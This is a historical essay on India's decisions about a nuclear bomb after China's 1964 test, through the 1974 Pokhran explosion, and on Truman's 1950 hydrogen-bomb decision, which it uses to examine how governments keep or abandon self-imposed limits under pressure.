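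Shastri also had allies on both wings of the party. Morarji Desai, a conservative who had wanted to be prime minister himself, told the meeting that a defence budget of 10 billion rupees was already causing hardship and that the extra cost of nuclear weapons would be "crushing". Krishna Menon, a left-winger whom the party had forced out as defence minister during the 1962 war, also supported Shastri, although he and Desai disliked each other intensely. With both men against a bomb, no wing of the party had a senior leader ready to take up the petitioners' cause.

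The committee resolved that India would go on using nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and would not enter a nuclear arms race. At the last minute, Shastri made a concession to his critics by including the words "at present" in his statement, "We cannot at present think in terms of making atomic bombs in India". The *Hindustan Times* called the outcome "nothing short of a miracle".

### The debate in parliament

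The Lok Sabha took up foreign affairs on 23 November, and members tabled three motions on the Chinese bomb: one for building an Indian bomb immediately, one for "nuclear-based defence installations", and one for a new foreign policy. Nath Pai, a socialist leader, accused the government of "sentimental platitudes" and of dragging in Gandhi, Nehru and the Buddha. Several Congress members were just as critical. Harish Chandra Mathur told the house that the government's one moral duty was the country's security.

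Shastri began by repeating that India would use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. The next day he conceded to members that the policy was not rigid and that the government would amend it if circumstances changed. He said that an individual might live and die for a conviction, but a politician could not. Chakma treats this speech as the moment when "no bomb ever" became "no bomb at present", although Shastri seems to have tried out the phrase on his party two weeks earlier.

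On 27 November the Jana Sangh moved that India should manufacture nuclear weapons. The government was worried because Congress was visibly divided, but it defeated the motion by a voice vote. In a voice vote, the chair judges which side is louder and nobody records names. Indian Express explains that many supporters of the bomb did not want to be seen siding with the Jana Sangh, which they considered hostile to India's religious minorities. The same motion from a respected Congress member might have done much better.

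Some people who supported Shastri's restraint did not share his reasons. Minoo Masani of the Swatantra Party, which represented big business, preferred Western protection. The two communist parties were reluctant to see India go nuclear but also opposed an alliance with the West. They could all vote against an Indian bomb but could not have agreed on an alternative, so Shastri had a majority for restraint only as long as nobody pressed him to choose one.

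The concession helped him win, because a Congress member who wanted a bomb could support the government that week without giving up hope of one later. But the words "at present" set no condition or date for changing the policy, so critics could reopen the question after every Chinese test.

The public was probably less of a threat to him than the party. In a survey by the political scientist Gerard Braunthal in early 1966, seven in ten respondents thought India should produce atomic weapons. But when pollsters asked more than 4,000 Indians about the country's problems before and after the 1962 war, none named nuclear war among the most worrying, even though fear of China had risen sharply. Those earlier polls came before the Chinese test, so opinion may have changed afterwards. Together, the surveys suggest that many voters liked the idea of a bomb but cared more about their standard of living.

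### What would a bomb cost?

Bhabha's prices match those the US Atomic Energy Commission had recently quoted for nuclear explosions in civil engineering, converted at five rupees to the dollar. The American prices were for one more device from an industry that already had its reactors, laboratories and test sites. India would have had to build much of this first. Plimsoll noted at the time that Bhabha's figures raised many questions about what "cost" included. He added that Canada had supplied its plant to India for peaceful use only.

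The figures also left out any means of delivering a bomb. The American ambassador, Chester Bowles, told Plimsoll that China could hit Indian cities from Tibet with missiles that had a range of 800 miles, while India would need missiles with a range of 2,000 miles to hit the main Chinese cities. R.K. Nehru made a similar argument in public, noting that Britain, with far more industry than India, had taken 13 years to reach what people called a modest nuclear strength.

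Shastri questioned Bhabha's numbers at the party meeting, and Bhabha later agreed that they were too low. In December 1964, after the vote in parliament, Shastri asked the British government what a nuclear force would cost. Britain's defence ministry put the cost of the bombs and the bombers to carry them at about $350 million, nearly 17 times Bhabha's price for 50 bombs, plus $50 million a year to run the force. *Perceptions and purpose of the bomb* (Joshi, 2021) cites the historian Susanna Schrafstetter's finding that these figures were highly inflated. British officials had a confidential report with much lower costs but did not show it to India. Britain had a motive to make a nuclear force look expensive, because it did not want India to have the bomb.

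Shastri had no access to the lower figure, and there is no sign that he knew the estimate was inflated. The estimate also arrived too late to win him either vote, though it gave him an official figure to set against Bhabha's in later arguments.

Even the British figure does not clearly support the word "crushing". At the exchange rate of the time, $350 million was about a sixth of the annual defence budget Desai had quoted, and the running costs were about 2.4% of it. Spending the $350 million over five or ten years would have been painful but possible. Shastri's point about competition was the stronger economic argument. Bombers would not have given India a reliable way to reach the big Chinese cities, so the $350 million would have been only a first instalment, and India was short of food and foreign currency.

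Supporters of the bomb responded to objections about its cost. The scholar Sisir Gupta doubted that economists would have let the United States explore space while Harlem was poor. The economist Raj Krishna accepted that India could not afford long-range missiles and a large stockpile, and proposed a small number of weapons for use against Chinese troops, with help from a superpower. His plan would have avoided much of the cost, but D. Som Dutt, a retired major general, thought such weapons would work in the Himalayas only if India used them over a wider area, which would escalate the war.

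### Two views of the threat inside the government

India's diplomats disagreed about what the Chinese test meant. J.S. Mehta, the chargé d'affaires in Beijing, wrote home in an assessment dated 19 October that China's means of delivering a bomb were unknown and that it would probably keep its nuclear programme modest and concentrate on its economy. He advised India to continue working for disarmament, keep a modest conventional defence and not build a bomb.

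K.R. Narayanan, who directed the foreign ministry's China division, came to the opposite conclusion in *India and the Chinese Bomb* (1964), a secret paper he circulated on 25 November, while parliament was debating. He accepted that the weapon would not matter militarily for ten or twenty years, but he was more worried about its political effects. He expected India's neighbours to adjust to Chinese power and Pakistan to become more hostile, and he thought China could press India on the border without having to use the bomb.

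Narayanan also attacked the limit itself, arguing that no declared policy could bind a nation forever, whatever happened. He thought the economic argument might backfire, because Indians would ask why communist China could afford both a bomb and growth when their own system could not. He rejected the idea that India could gain influence by being able to build a bomb without building one. He wrote that informed people had known for two years that China was making a bomb, but that China gained no extra prestige until the explosion.

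His colleagues ignored the paper. Mehta's view was closer to that of the prime minister's office and the armed forces. A defence ministry note of August 1965 summarised a report by the chiefs of staff, who saw the Chinese bomb as a long-term threat but were mainly concerned about China's conventional army. Shastri told reporters that year that the atom bomb was "not going to fall on India tomorrow".

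Shastri's refusal may not have rested on this analysis. George Perkovich, whose history of the Indian bomb Mukherjee and Sagar discuss, found no evidence that it was based on a systematic study of the military threat. But the foreign minister, Swaran Singh, later told parliament that the government had made a careful assessment with the service chiefs when China first tested. Mehta's report reached Delhi within days, but on the day Mehta dated it, Shastri announced that the policy would not change. The official assessments probably made him more confident in a decision he had already made.

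### The explosion project

After the voice vote, Shastri still had to satisfy the Congress members of parliament, whose executive committee had grown powerful since it helped force Menon out. According to the Indian Express, he told them that Bhabha had assured him nuclear explosives could be used constructively, for instance to tunnel through a mountain or dig a canal. He was therefore authorising a Subterranean Nuclear Explosion Project.

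Using nuclear explosions for civil engineering was a respectable idea at the time. The United States had its own programme, Project Plowshare, to study their use in mining and excavation. But a nuclear explosive for digging a canal works the same way as a bomb. A weapon differs in that it must be light and sturdy enough for an aircraft or missile to carry, and is intended for use in war. Scientists who could build the civil device would therefore have solved most of the problems of building a crude bomb.

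In the terms used for the invented case, the project was both a partial concession and a hedge. Shastri allowed only theoretical work, and Perkovich thinks he did not fully understand what he had agreed to. Shastri would have struggled to find out, because Bhabha was both the project's sponsor and the government's chief expert on it.

Historians disagree about when Shastri approved the project, and his likely motive depends on the date. Indian Express puts the decision soon after the debate of November 1964, which would make it a concession in return for his party's support. Chakma dates the authorisation to November 1965. By then, India had fought a second war with Pakistan, China had threatened "grave consequences" during the fighting, and about 100 members of parliament had petitioned Shastri to build nuclear weapons at once. Approval at that point would look more like a response to danger.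 Shastri may have promised the project in 1964 and formally approved it a year later. He had mentioned peaceful nuclear explosives to parliament by 27 November 1964, so he probably took up the idea to manage his party, even if the war hastened the work.

### The search for a guarantee

Shastri also looked for a substitute abroad. On 18 October 1964, President Lyndon Johnson had promised "strong support" against nuclear blackmail to countries that did not seek nuclear weapons. Indian diplomats pressed for a more explicit promise, but American officials saw no reason to go further.

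India had its own reasons to hesitate over foreign protection. It was non-aligned, belonging to neither the American nor the Soviet bloc, and many Indians thought that it would lose its independence if it relied on another country's protection. They also doubted that such protection would work. Two weeks after the test, India's ambassador in Washington, B.K. Nehru, told the head of the American arms control agency that the United States would not attack China for India's sake if the Soviet Union promised to help China.

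In London in early December, Shastri asked the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, for a broader arrangement in which the nuclear powers would protect all non-nuclear countries, so that India would not have to accept special protection from one bloc. This was easier to defend at home but much harder to obtain, since the United States and the Soviet Union would have had to agree on when to act together against a third nuclear power. Chakma describes Shastri as half-hearted and indecisive, and the form of his request supports that judgement. R.K. Nehru thought an informal guarantee from the great powers would be enough. H.M. Patel, a retired senior civil servant, wanted a firm arrangement with the West, even if it meant giving up non-alignment.

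The 1965 war weakened the case for relying on other countries. Western governments withheld arms, and the members of parliament who petitioned Shastri that September wrote that Indian security must not depend on the "mercy or whim" of so-called friends. But China never carried out its threat to open a second front, so the war did not show that India needed a bomb to keep China out.

The government kept seeking security guarantees. In June 1968 the UN Security Council passed a resolution welcoming promises by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to seek immediate Council action if a nuclear power threatened a non-nuclear state. India abstained. The resolution created no new duty to defend anyone, and any of the three could still veto action. But the search for guarantees had at least allowed Shastri and his successor to tell parliament for more than three years that they were pursuing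 an alternative to building a bomb.

### Indira Gandhi, Sarabhai and the debates of 1970

Shastri died on 11 January 1966, and Bhabha died in an air crash two weeks later. Indira Gandhi, Nehru's daughter, became prime minister and chose Vikram Sarabhai, a physicist who had founded India's space programme, to lead the Atomic Energy Commission.

China tested for the third time on 9 May, and the Lok Sabha questioned the government the next day. The record, *Thermo-nuclear explosion by China* (1966), shows members from several parties demanding a new policy. Hari Vishnu Kamath summed up the old one as "we can make the bomb, but we would not do it". Swaran Singh replied that the government had expected more Chinese tests when it made its first assessment in 1964, so a third did not invalidate its conclusion. This answer usefully separated events the government had allowed for from events that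 should change its mind, but he did not name any of the latter.

Indira Gandhi told members that India was "increasing our know-how" in the meantime, and that she did not see how one or two bombs would help. D.C. Sharma repeatedly asked whether India would seek technical parity with China. Swaran Singh assured him that India would develop its nuclear capacity to the maximum, but for peaceful purposes.

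Members of parliament did not know that the explosion work was about to stop. Sarabhai argued that a single test would not make India safer without a system of missiles, radar and industry behind it. He cut back the theoretical work that Bhabha had begun and put more effort into space research. His decision conflicted with the prime minister's promise of know-how, but it prevailed for a while because the Atomic Energy Commission worked largely in secret and answered only to the prime minister. But scientists under Raja Ramanna at the Trombay laboratory resumed research on explosives in the late 1960s.

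The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the great powers completed in 1968, made it harder for India to leave the question of nuclear weapons open. It forbids its non-nuclear members to make nuclear explosives of any kind, including peaceful ones. India had wanted the nuclear powers to accept limits too, including a complete ban on tests and a halt to weapons production. The treaty contained neither, and India refused to sign. Indira Gandhi still opposed a weapons programme, telling parliament that year that an arms race might endanger India's internal security by burdening its economy.

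By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb and a missile with a nuclear warhead. In April 1970 it launched its first satellite, which showed its progress with larger rockets. The Lok Sabha was already discussing nuclear policy that month. Samar Guha, a socialist, had secured a discussion of peaceful nuclear engineering for 20 April. According to documents that Joshi found, officials then prepared a secret brief for the prime minister on a motion by Kanwar Lal Gupta of the Jana Sangh about the "manufacture of an atom bomb". Four days after the satellite launch, Narayanan resubmitted his 1964 paper, noting that its arguments were more relevant than before.

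The government again refused to build weapons. Its opponents had more evidence of Chinese capability than in 1964, but they were less likely to surprise the leadership, and ministers had been answering them for six years. The civil project was harder to oppose, because a member who asked for nuclear explosives to dig canals was only asking for something Shastri had already approved.

### The test of 1974

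Sarabhai died in December 1971, the month India defeated Pakistan in the war that created Bangladesh. His successor, Homi Sethna, was more willing to carry out an explosion, and Indira Gandhi let the scientists go ahead in 1972. On 18 May 1974 they exploded a plutonium device underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The government called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said India had no intention of making nuclear weapons.

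There were several possible dates for the override, depending on what the limit covered.

| Date | What the government did | What it still refused to do |
|---|---|---|
| November 1964 | Added "at present" to its refusal | Make weapons or set off an explosion |
| 1964 or 1965 | Approved theoretical work on peaceful explosions | Make weapons or a finished device |
| 1968 | Refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Make weapons or a finished device |
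| 1972 | Allowed scientists to build a device | Make weapons |
| May 1974 | Exploded the device | Make or deploy weapons |
| May 1998 | Tested five devices and declared itself a nuclear power | Nothing in the original limit |

The concessions of 1964 and 1965 weakened the limit but did not override it. Sarabhai could still cut back the explosion work, and did, and refusing the treaty did not commit India to build anything. The best date for the override is 1972, when the government decided to build an explosive device, the one step that separated a civil nuclear programme from a bomb. Other countries found out only in 1974.

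The government could argue that it had kept its promise not to make weapons, because the device was too large and delicate to be one. After the test it did not order an arsenal. P.N. Haksar, one of Indira Gandhi's closest advisers, refused the scientists money for further tests and said that India could not afford "a programme of bangs". India did not test again for 24 years. The government therefore kept its limit on fielding weapons long after it had dropped its limit on building a nuclear device. But foreign governments saw no useful difference between the device and a bomb. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, whose plutonium had come from the Canadian reactor, and the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their controls.

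The threat from China does not explain well why India tested in 1974. India had signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union in August 1971, and Pakistan was weaker after losing that year's war, so India was arguably safer than it had been for a decade. At home, the government faced high inflation and a national railway strike. Sagan used India to illustrate his domestic-politics model, arguing that the scientists had pushed for the test and that it served an unpopular prime minister, Indira Gandhi. Gandhi's approval did rise afterwards, but this does not prove that she expected it to, and she had let the scientists proceed in 1972, when she was still popular after the victory over Pakistan.

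### Why India held back

Perkovich attributes India's restraint at least partly to its leaders' moral aversion to nuclear weapons. He attributes Shastri's concession on peaceful explosions to Bhabha's influence and Shastri's need to placate his party. The explanation of the concession is convincing. Shastri's retreats came at the party meeting, in a hostile parliamentary debate and before a restive executive committee, and each gave his critics the least that would keep them in line. The moral argument is harder to test, because he always combined it with the economic one. His moral language was probably sincere, but he also asked Britain what the bomb cost, which he would have had little need to do if his objections were only moral.

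Mukherjee and Sagar dispute that aversion was general. They read journals, manifestos and speeches from the 1960s and found both sides arguing mostly about cost, military usefulness and the reliability of foreign promises. They admit that some writers may have presented moral convictions as practical arguments, but reply that this would have made sense only if many readers found practical arguments persuasive. Their sources are good evidence of what educated Indians thought worth saying in print, but can't show why the government refused the bomb, since equally practical people wanted to build it. Mukherjee and Sagar explain the refusal by the prime minister's power over foreign policy and Congress's dominance, which allowed him to overrule a majority of those who spoke, but these factors don't explain how Shastri formed his opinion.

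Joshi offers a reason for the opinion, arguing from recently declassified files that Indian leaders did not take the Chinese nuclear threat very seriously, believed that superpower rivalry would deter China, and worried about the political consequences of an Indian bomb. Mehta's report and the chiefs' assessment support him. So does Indira Gandhi's remark in 1966 that it was a misconception that China could attack any country with impunity. However, leaders who do not want to build a weapon have a reason to prefer low estimates, and Narayanan's paper shows that a higher one was available. Still, the low estimate held up well, since China never used its bomb to coerce India in the way Narayanan had feared.

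Andrew Kennedy's article *India's Nuclear Odyssey* (2011) puts more weight on outside help. It argues that India could hold back because it had implicit protection, first mainly from the United States and later from the Soviet Union, and that it moved towards weapons as that protection became less reliable. This fits Bhabha's private belief that the superpowers would not stand by if China threatened India with a nuclear attack. It also explains how the government could feel fairly safe after failing to get a formal guarantee. But many Indians did not feel protected, and the 1974 explosion came when India's ties with the Soviet Union were strongest. Kennedy's argument explains why India did not build an arsenal after the test better than it explains the test itself.

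Unlike these accounts, *Ploughshares and Swords* (Sarkar, 2022) explains why India's nuclear establishment was able to produce an explosion under a policy that forbade weapons. Sarkar argues that the programme's leaders wanted freedom of action above all, and deliberately kept it unclear which technologies were civil and which were military. The ambiguity helped them get round foreign controls and deflect criticism at home. It also reduced democratic accountability, as did the location of the programme's headquarters in Bombay, nearly 900 miles from parliament. When Shastri needed something to offer his party in 1964, he could offer a peaceful explosion because Bhabha had kept that option open.

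The most likely explanation combines several of these explanations. Shastri did not want a bomb, and his officials told him he could do without one for some years. His office and his allies gave him the power to refuse, but his majority was insecure, so he won support with a civil project whose military use few members of parliament could judge. Sarabhai held the project back as long as he ran the commission. After he died, nobody in charge objected to the explosion, and the declared limit did not forbid it.

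India avoided the cost of an arsenal during years of drought and food shortages, and China did not attack it. The harm from its restraint was largely diplomatic. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only states that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. If India had started in October 1964 and built a bomb in the 18 months Bhabha estimated, it would have tested in April 1966 and qualified. His estimate was probably too optimistic, since Indian leaders thought in March 1965 that a bomb might take up to five years. Even if India had tested in time, the negotiators could have chosen an earlier date to keep it out. The treaty left India permanently outside the recognised group, and Indian governments resented this for decades.

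## Keeping the decision open: the American hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

President Harry Truman faced almost no public argument over whether the United States should try to build a hydrogen bomb, whereas Shastri had to defend his refusal before a party meeting and a parliament. On 31 January 1950, four months after announcing the first Soviet atomic test, Truman met three advisers and approved the work. Little was left to decide by then. The meeting lasted seven minutes, according to a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books by McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser.

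A leader's options can narrow a lot before the formal decision. Suppose the invented minister asks the staff only whether the rival could black out a working grid, and they say it could. If nobody has written a paper on an alternative by the time the opposition's motion comes to a vote on Friday, the minister can still refuse a programme but has nothing to offer instead.

### Advice against a programme, but no limit

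The Soviet test surprised most of Washington. The Navy had not expected a Soviet bomb until 1965 and the Army not until 1960, though the Air Force had predicted one by 1952, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But most atomic scientists had expected at the end of the war that the Soviet Union would need four or five years, recalls the physicist Herbert York, later the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). The Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one.

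The Soviet device was a fission bomb, which gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms, and the United States already had dozens of these. Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would fuse light atoms and might release 1,000 times as much energy. The argument in Washington was about a weapon that neither country had.

Experts advised Truman against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, but the United States had never promised not to build one. Its physicists had worked on the theory for seven years, though at low priority, and no statement, rule or law required them to stop.

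This makes the case a poor test of whether a limit can survive pressure. Truman's advisers wanted him to create a limit a few weeks after the rival's demonstration, which is harder than keeping one. Shastri could say he was continuing Nehru's policy, so Indians who wanted a bomb had to argue for a change, whereas in Washington the people who wanted restraint needed the president to do something new. The case is more useful as evidence of how a government under pressure reaches a decision.

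### The General Advisory Committee

On 5 October 1949 Lewis Strauss urged committing talent and money to the hydrogen bomb, if necessary on a scale comparable to the effort that had produced the first atomic bombs. Strauss was one of five members of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that made the country's nuclear weapons. The AEC put the question to its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), whose technical advice had almost always prevailed. The committee, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, met on 29 and 30 October. Eight of its nine members attended, and all eight opposed an all-out effort.

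They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. They wanted the AEC to work harder on battlefield bombs and to study how to produce more bomb material. They also supported the "booster", a fission bomb that uses a small amount of fusion fuel to increase its efficiency.

The Super the committee considered would use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, probably with the help of tritium, another form that is much harder to produce. Theory could not show whether a design would work, so scientists would have to build the essential parts and explode them, perhaps many times. The committee still gave a determined effort "a better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. York thinks the forecast could hardly have been more positive at the time. Such a favourable forecast is good evidence that the scientists were not disguising a moral objection as a technical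 one.

They were less sure of its military value. Most of them expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs, but to devastate only 20 to 100 times the area. A blast spreads in three dimensions while a city is roughly flat, so the area grows more slowly than the energy:

area ratio = (energy ratio)^(2/3), and 1,000^(2/3) = 100.

A thousand ordinary bombs would destroy about ten times as much area as one Super with the same total energy, if enough aircraft got through. But deuterium was cheap and a Super would need only one aircraft, so the committee could not tell which weapon would do more damage per dollar.

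The members disagreed about what the government should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed an annex calling for an unqualified commitment never to produce the Super, which they feared might become "a weapon of genocide". They accepted that the Soviet Union might build one anyway, but argued that an American programme would not deter it and that the United States could answer an attack just as effectively with its stock of atomic bombs. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example.

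Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics, wrote the other annex. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. The pledge would not need inspectors, because nobody could get far without a test, and other countries could probably detect one from a distance. The committee's main report describes their position as a commitment conditional on the Soviet response, but they did not state that condition in their annex. To turn the proposal into policy, officials would have had to ask them what the United States should do if Moscow refused.

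Several of these scientists had changed their minds, some more than once. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that Oppenheimer and Fermi supported the Super during the war, opposed it in late 1945 and supported work on it again by 1947. As late as 21 October 1949, Oppenheimer thought the country could not avoid exploring the weapon. The proposal had also changed, from slow research to a crash programme, so a scientist could consistently support one and oppose the other. But that change does not explain why the majority wrote "never", a word that made their advice easier to dismiss.

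### A divided commission and a well-organised campaign

AEC chairman David Lilienthal sent Truman the commissioners' views in a November memorandum, published in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against developing the Super "at this time". Gordon Dean and Strauss disagreed. Dean argued that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and might shake Western Europe's confidence.

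All five accepted that the Soviet Union could probably build the weapon about as fast as the United States. They believed that American instruments would detect the first Soviet test. They also agreed that the Super might add little to American retaliatory power by 1956, and that the United States might be more vulnerable than the Soviet Union to a bomb delivered by ship.

Three commissioners, from both sides of the vote, suggested negotiating. Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls before going ahead. Smyth wanted to combine a refusal with a public offer of new negotiations, and pointed out that the government could reverse a refusal more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Truman passed the question to a committee of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defence Secretary Louis Johnson. Their staff never studied a proposal for both countries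 to hold back.

Supporters of the weapon had been working together since early October. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez backed Strauss, as did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. They lobbied the Pentagon, and Strauss spoke to Sidney Souers, the president's senior aide on national security. Truman encouraged Strauss, through Souers, to press for an early decision.

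In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), Strauss argued that the Super could be critically useful against a large army or an attempted landing on American shores. He added that scientists had used similar language about the atomic bomb's destructive power in 1941. McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word brief and hinted that Congress might react badly to a refusal. The Super's advocates were mostly the scientists, officers and politicians that Sagan's model predicts, though several seem to have been genuinely afraid of the Soviet Union.

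The opponents did much less to press their case. Members of the General Advisory Committee kept their advice secret and did not lobby for it, which Rabi later regretted. Even the AEC, where a majority advised restraint, warned Truman in its memorandum that McMahon's committee was about to act and that the committee's visitors to the laboratories had come back enthusiastic.

On 1 November Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, a member of McMahon's committee, mentioned the secret project on television. Nobody followed it up for nearly three weeks, and then only one story appeared. In mid-January the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop, and then James Reston of the *New York Times*, wrote about it in more depth. None of them took a side. But Truman was furious with the Alsops and wanted to decide before a public debate could force a decision on him, so the leak affected the timing of the decision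 more than its content.

### The seven-minute meeting

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote on 23 November that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States not to, and that American restraint would not stop others from building it. They thought these points outweighed any moral objection. They wanted the government to find out whether the weapon was feasible, but did not ask for a crash programme. By 19 January Truman had decided that their paper "made good sense", and he told Acheson that he hoped for an early report.

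Acheson had talked to Oppenheimer and Conant, but neither could give him a solid reason to think that Stalin would follow an American example. He then drafted a report that all three committee members could sign, removing a paragraph explicitly deferring the decision on development to satisfy Johnson and adding a proposal for a general review of military and foreign policy to satisfy Lilienthal. Lilienthal had hoped that the government would finish the review before it acted, but Truman ordered the review and the weapons work on the same day.

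The review produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which called for a large military build-up. *NSC 68* quotes the January report, which raised the question of whether a programme to determine feasibility "prejudges the more fundamental decisions" about what to do if a test succeeded. Truman had approved the programme before anyone answered that question.

At the meeting on 31 January, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" His advisers nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. This account comes from Acheson's assistant, who probably heard it from Acheson. Lilienthal tried to explain his misgivings, but Truman cut him short. The president did not read the supporting analysis.

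In his letter to Lilienthal (1950) of the same day, Truman directed the AEC to determine whether the weapon was technically feasible, at a pace it would set with the Pentagon. In a public statement reproduced in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014), he justified the decision as part of his responsibility as commander in chief. He said only that he had told the AEC "to continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

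This decision left the choice less open than it sounds. The General Advisory Committee had explained that the only way to learn whether a Super worked was to build one and explode it. A feasibility programme would therefore involve most of the work of making the weapon, and a successful test would give its supporters a much stronger case for production. The political scientist Warner Schilling aptly subtitled his 1961 article *The H-Bomb Decision* "how to decide without actually choosing".

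The choice did not stay open for long. In early March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort. Even in August, according to Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950), it was impossible to say whether any such weapon was feasible or made economic sense. In a later memorandum, published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the Pentagon was already weighing the value of having about 100 bombs ready for delivery.

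The espionage case of Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, came too late to explain the January decision. *Truman announces development of H-bomb* (2010), on History.com, lists both the Soviet test and the discovery that he was a Soviet spy as background to the announcement. But Bundy points out that Fuchs confessed only four days before the meeting, and Truman had favoured the weapon since at least 19 January. British police arrested Fuchs on 2 February. The news may have helped bring about the March order, and would have made it harder for Truman to defend a refusal.

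### Did domestic pressure decide the matter?

According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman complained that the military establishment was "blitzing" him into the decision. He knew that McMahon's committee wanted the weapon. On 29 January Senator Tom Connally, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, said publicly that the country should go ahead. Connally also sat on McMahon's committee, according to the member list in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *The Hydrogen Bomb and International Control* (1950). If Truman had refused, these senators could have held hearings and accused him of giving the Soviet Union a lead.

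But History Today also judges that Truman had little doubt about what he would have to do. In October, before most of the lobbying, he encouraged Strauss, though only to seek an early decision. Voters could hardly have forced him, because few had heard of the weapon before January. Communists had just won the civil war in China, the Berlin blockade was recent, and neither Truman nor Acheson trusted Soviet promises. In terms of the political penalty model, Truman seems to have thought a Soviet bomb likely enough to justify a programme even without a penalty.

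Truman would therefore probably have gone ahead without the pressure, though perhaps some months later. The pressure mattered mainly because it shortened the time for studying alternatives. The technical programme did not require a decision in January, so his advisers could have used those months to examine the Fermi–Rabi pledge or the secret approach that Dean and Strauss suggested, while theoretical work continued.

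### What would waiting have cost?

York compared the first American and Soviet thermonuclear tests and concluded that Strauss was almost certainly wrong to believe that Truman had acted "in the very nick of time". Strauss believed this because the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device less than a year after the United States did. The American test of November 1952, called Mike, released as much energy as ten million tons of TNT, or ten megatons. It used a two-stage design by Teller and Stanislaw Ulam, in which a small fission bomb can ignite almost any amount of fusion fuel. The Soviet device of August 1953 did not work this way and released only a few hundred kilotons, probably less than King, a 500-kiloton American fission bomb tested in the same month as Mike.

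York then imagined that Truman had followed the committee's advice, which included improving fission bombs, while the Soviet Union went ahead with the hydrogen bomb. He assumed that the United States would have started a crash programme after the Soviet test of 1953. In his table, a true superbomb is one that can produce a very large explosion with relatively little fissionable material.

| Test | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
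|---|---|---|---|
| American 500-kiloton fission bomb | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
| Soviet bomb with some fusion fuel | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American superbomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

Even in the worst case, the United States would have tested between two months before the Soviet Union and five months after it. York thought this gap would hardly matter, because a country typically needs several years after a first test to deploy many weapons. The United States also had far more fission bombs and more capacity to build new ones. Waiting might have postponed the superbomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control, were both in power. York thought an agreement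 was much less likely than not, but would have been valuable enough to justify a small risk.

Historians have learned much more about the Soviet programme since York wrote. Soviet physicists had begun to study thermonuclear weapons by 1946, and Igor Tamm formed a group to work on them in 1948. His colleague Andrei Sakharov soon proposed the design that the Soviets tested in 1953. The Soviet government formally ordered the development of a hydrogen bomb in February 1950, weeks after Truman's announcement, but the work was well under way by then. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. This makes the majority's hope of leading by example look very weak.

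York's estimate is less affected, because he had assumed that the Soviet Union would ignore American restraint. It is harder to say how long the Soviet superbomb would have taken without the Mike test. York thought that the test showed Soviet scientists that a much better design existed, and that they might have found clues in its fallout. Veterans of the Soviet programme have since denied learning anything useful from the fallout. Soviet scientists worked out a two-stage design in the spring of 1954, around the time of a large American test series. Those tests may have encouraged them, but they might have found the design anyway, so York's worst case deserves more weight than he gave it.

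York's American dates are uncertain too. Teller and Ulam had their idea during calculations for a 1951 test that the government had planned in response to the first Soviet bomb. As York says, a later programme would have had faster computers and results from the booster tests, but these would not have guaranteed the idea by a particular date. If the Americans had needed two more years, the Soviet Union would have had the only superbombs for a while. The American fission stockpile would still have made an attack extremely dangerous for the Soviet Union, so York's argument that waiting would not have been a disaster is strong, though his claim that it would have had almost no disadvantages is weaker.

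Bundy accepted York's technical case but thought no president could have avoided severe political damage if the Soviet Union had seemed to break through while the United States held back. He concluded that Truman was right given the choice before him, but objected that the choice was too narrow.

### The proposal that nobody studied

Bundy thought the United States could have offered the Soviet Union a ban on thermonuclear tests. Each side could have monitored the other from outside its borders, just as the United States had detected the Soviet fission test, and theoretical research could have continued. Such a ban would have addressed Truman's question about the Russians better than a renunciation, because a Soviet hydrogen bomb would have required a test that the Americans could probably have detected. The Fermi–Rabi annex already contained most of this idea.

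The ban would have been difficult to draft. The United States was planning to test a boosted fission bomb in 1951, which also involves fusion, so the ban would have needed a threshold. The American government would also have had to decide what to do if Stalin refused, as he may well have done. But making an offer need not have taken long, and Truman could have continued the theoretical work while he waited for a reply.

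There is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain their proposal further. Oppenheimer understood it but warned George Kennan, a senior State Department adviser, that any plan less strict than the American control proposal of 1946 would cause too much dissent to win approval in time. A ban could keep hydrogen bombs out of the world only if it began before the first test. Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime science, tried to persuade Acheson of this in early 1952, but by then Acheson was unwilling to change a programme with so much technical and political support.

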